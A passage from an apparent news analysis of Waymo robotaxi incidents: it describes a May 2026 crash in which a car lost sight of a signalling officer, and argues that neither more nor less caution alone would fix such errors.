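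The crash in the second row happened on 8 May 2026 and led to a separate recall. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled, then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

None of these reports attributes a failure to the software change that followed the blackout, and none of the failures involved dark traffic lights. But the pairs in the table give reason to doubt that Waymo could solve the problem just by making its cars more or less cautious. More caution might have kept the car out of the floodwater in San Antonio, but it would have left more cars stopped in San Francisco. A car that could judge the depth of the water, or keep track of an officer it can no longer see, could avoid both kinds of error.
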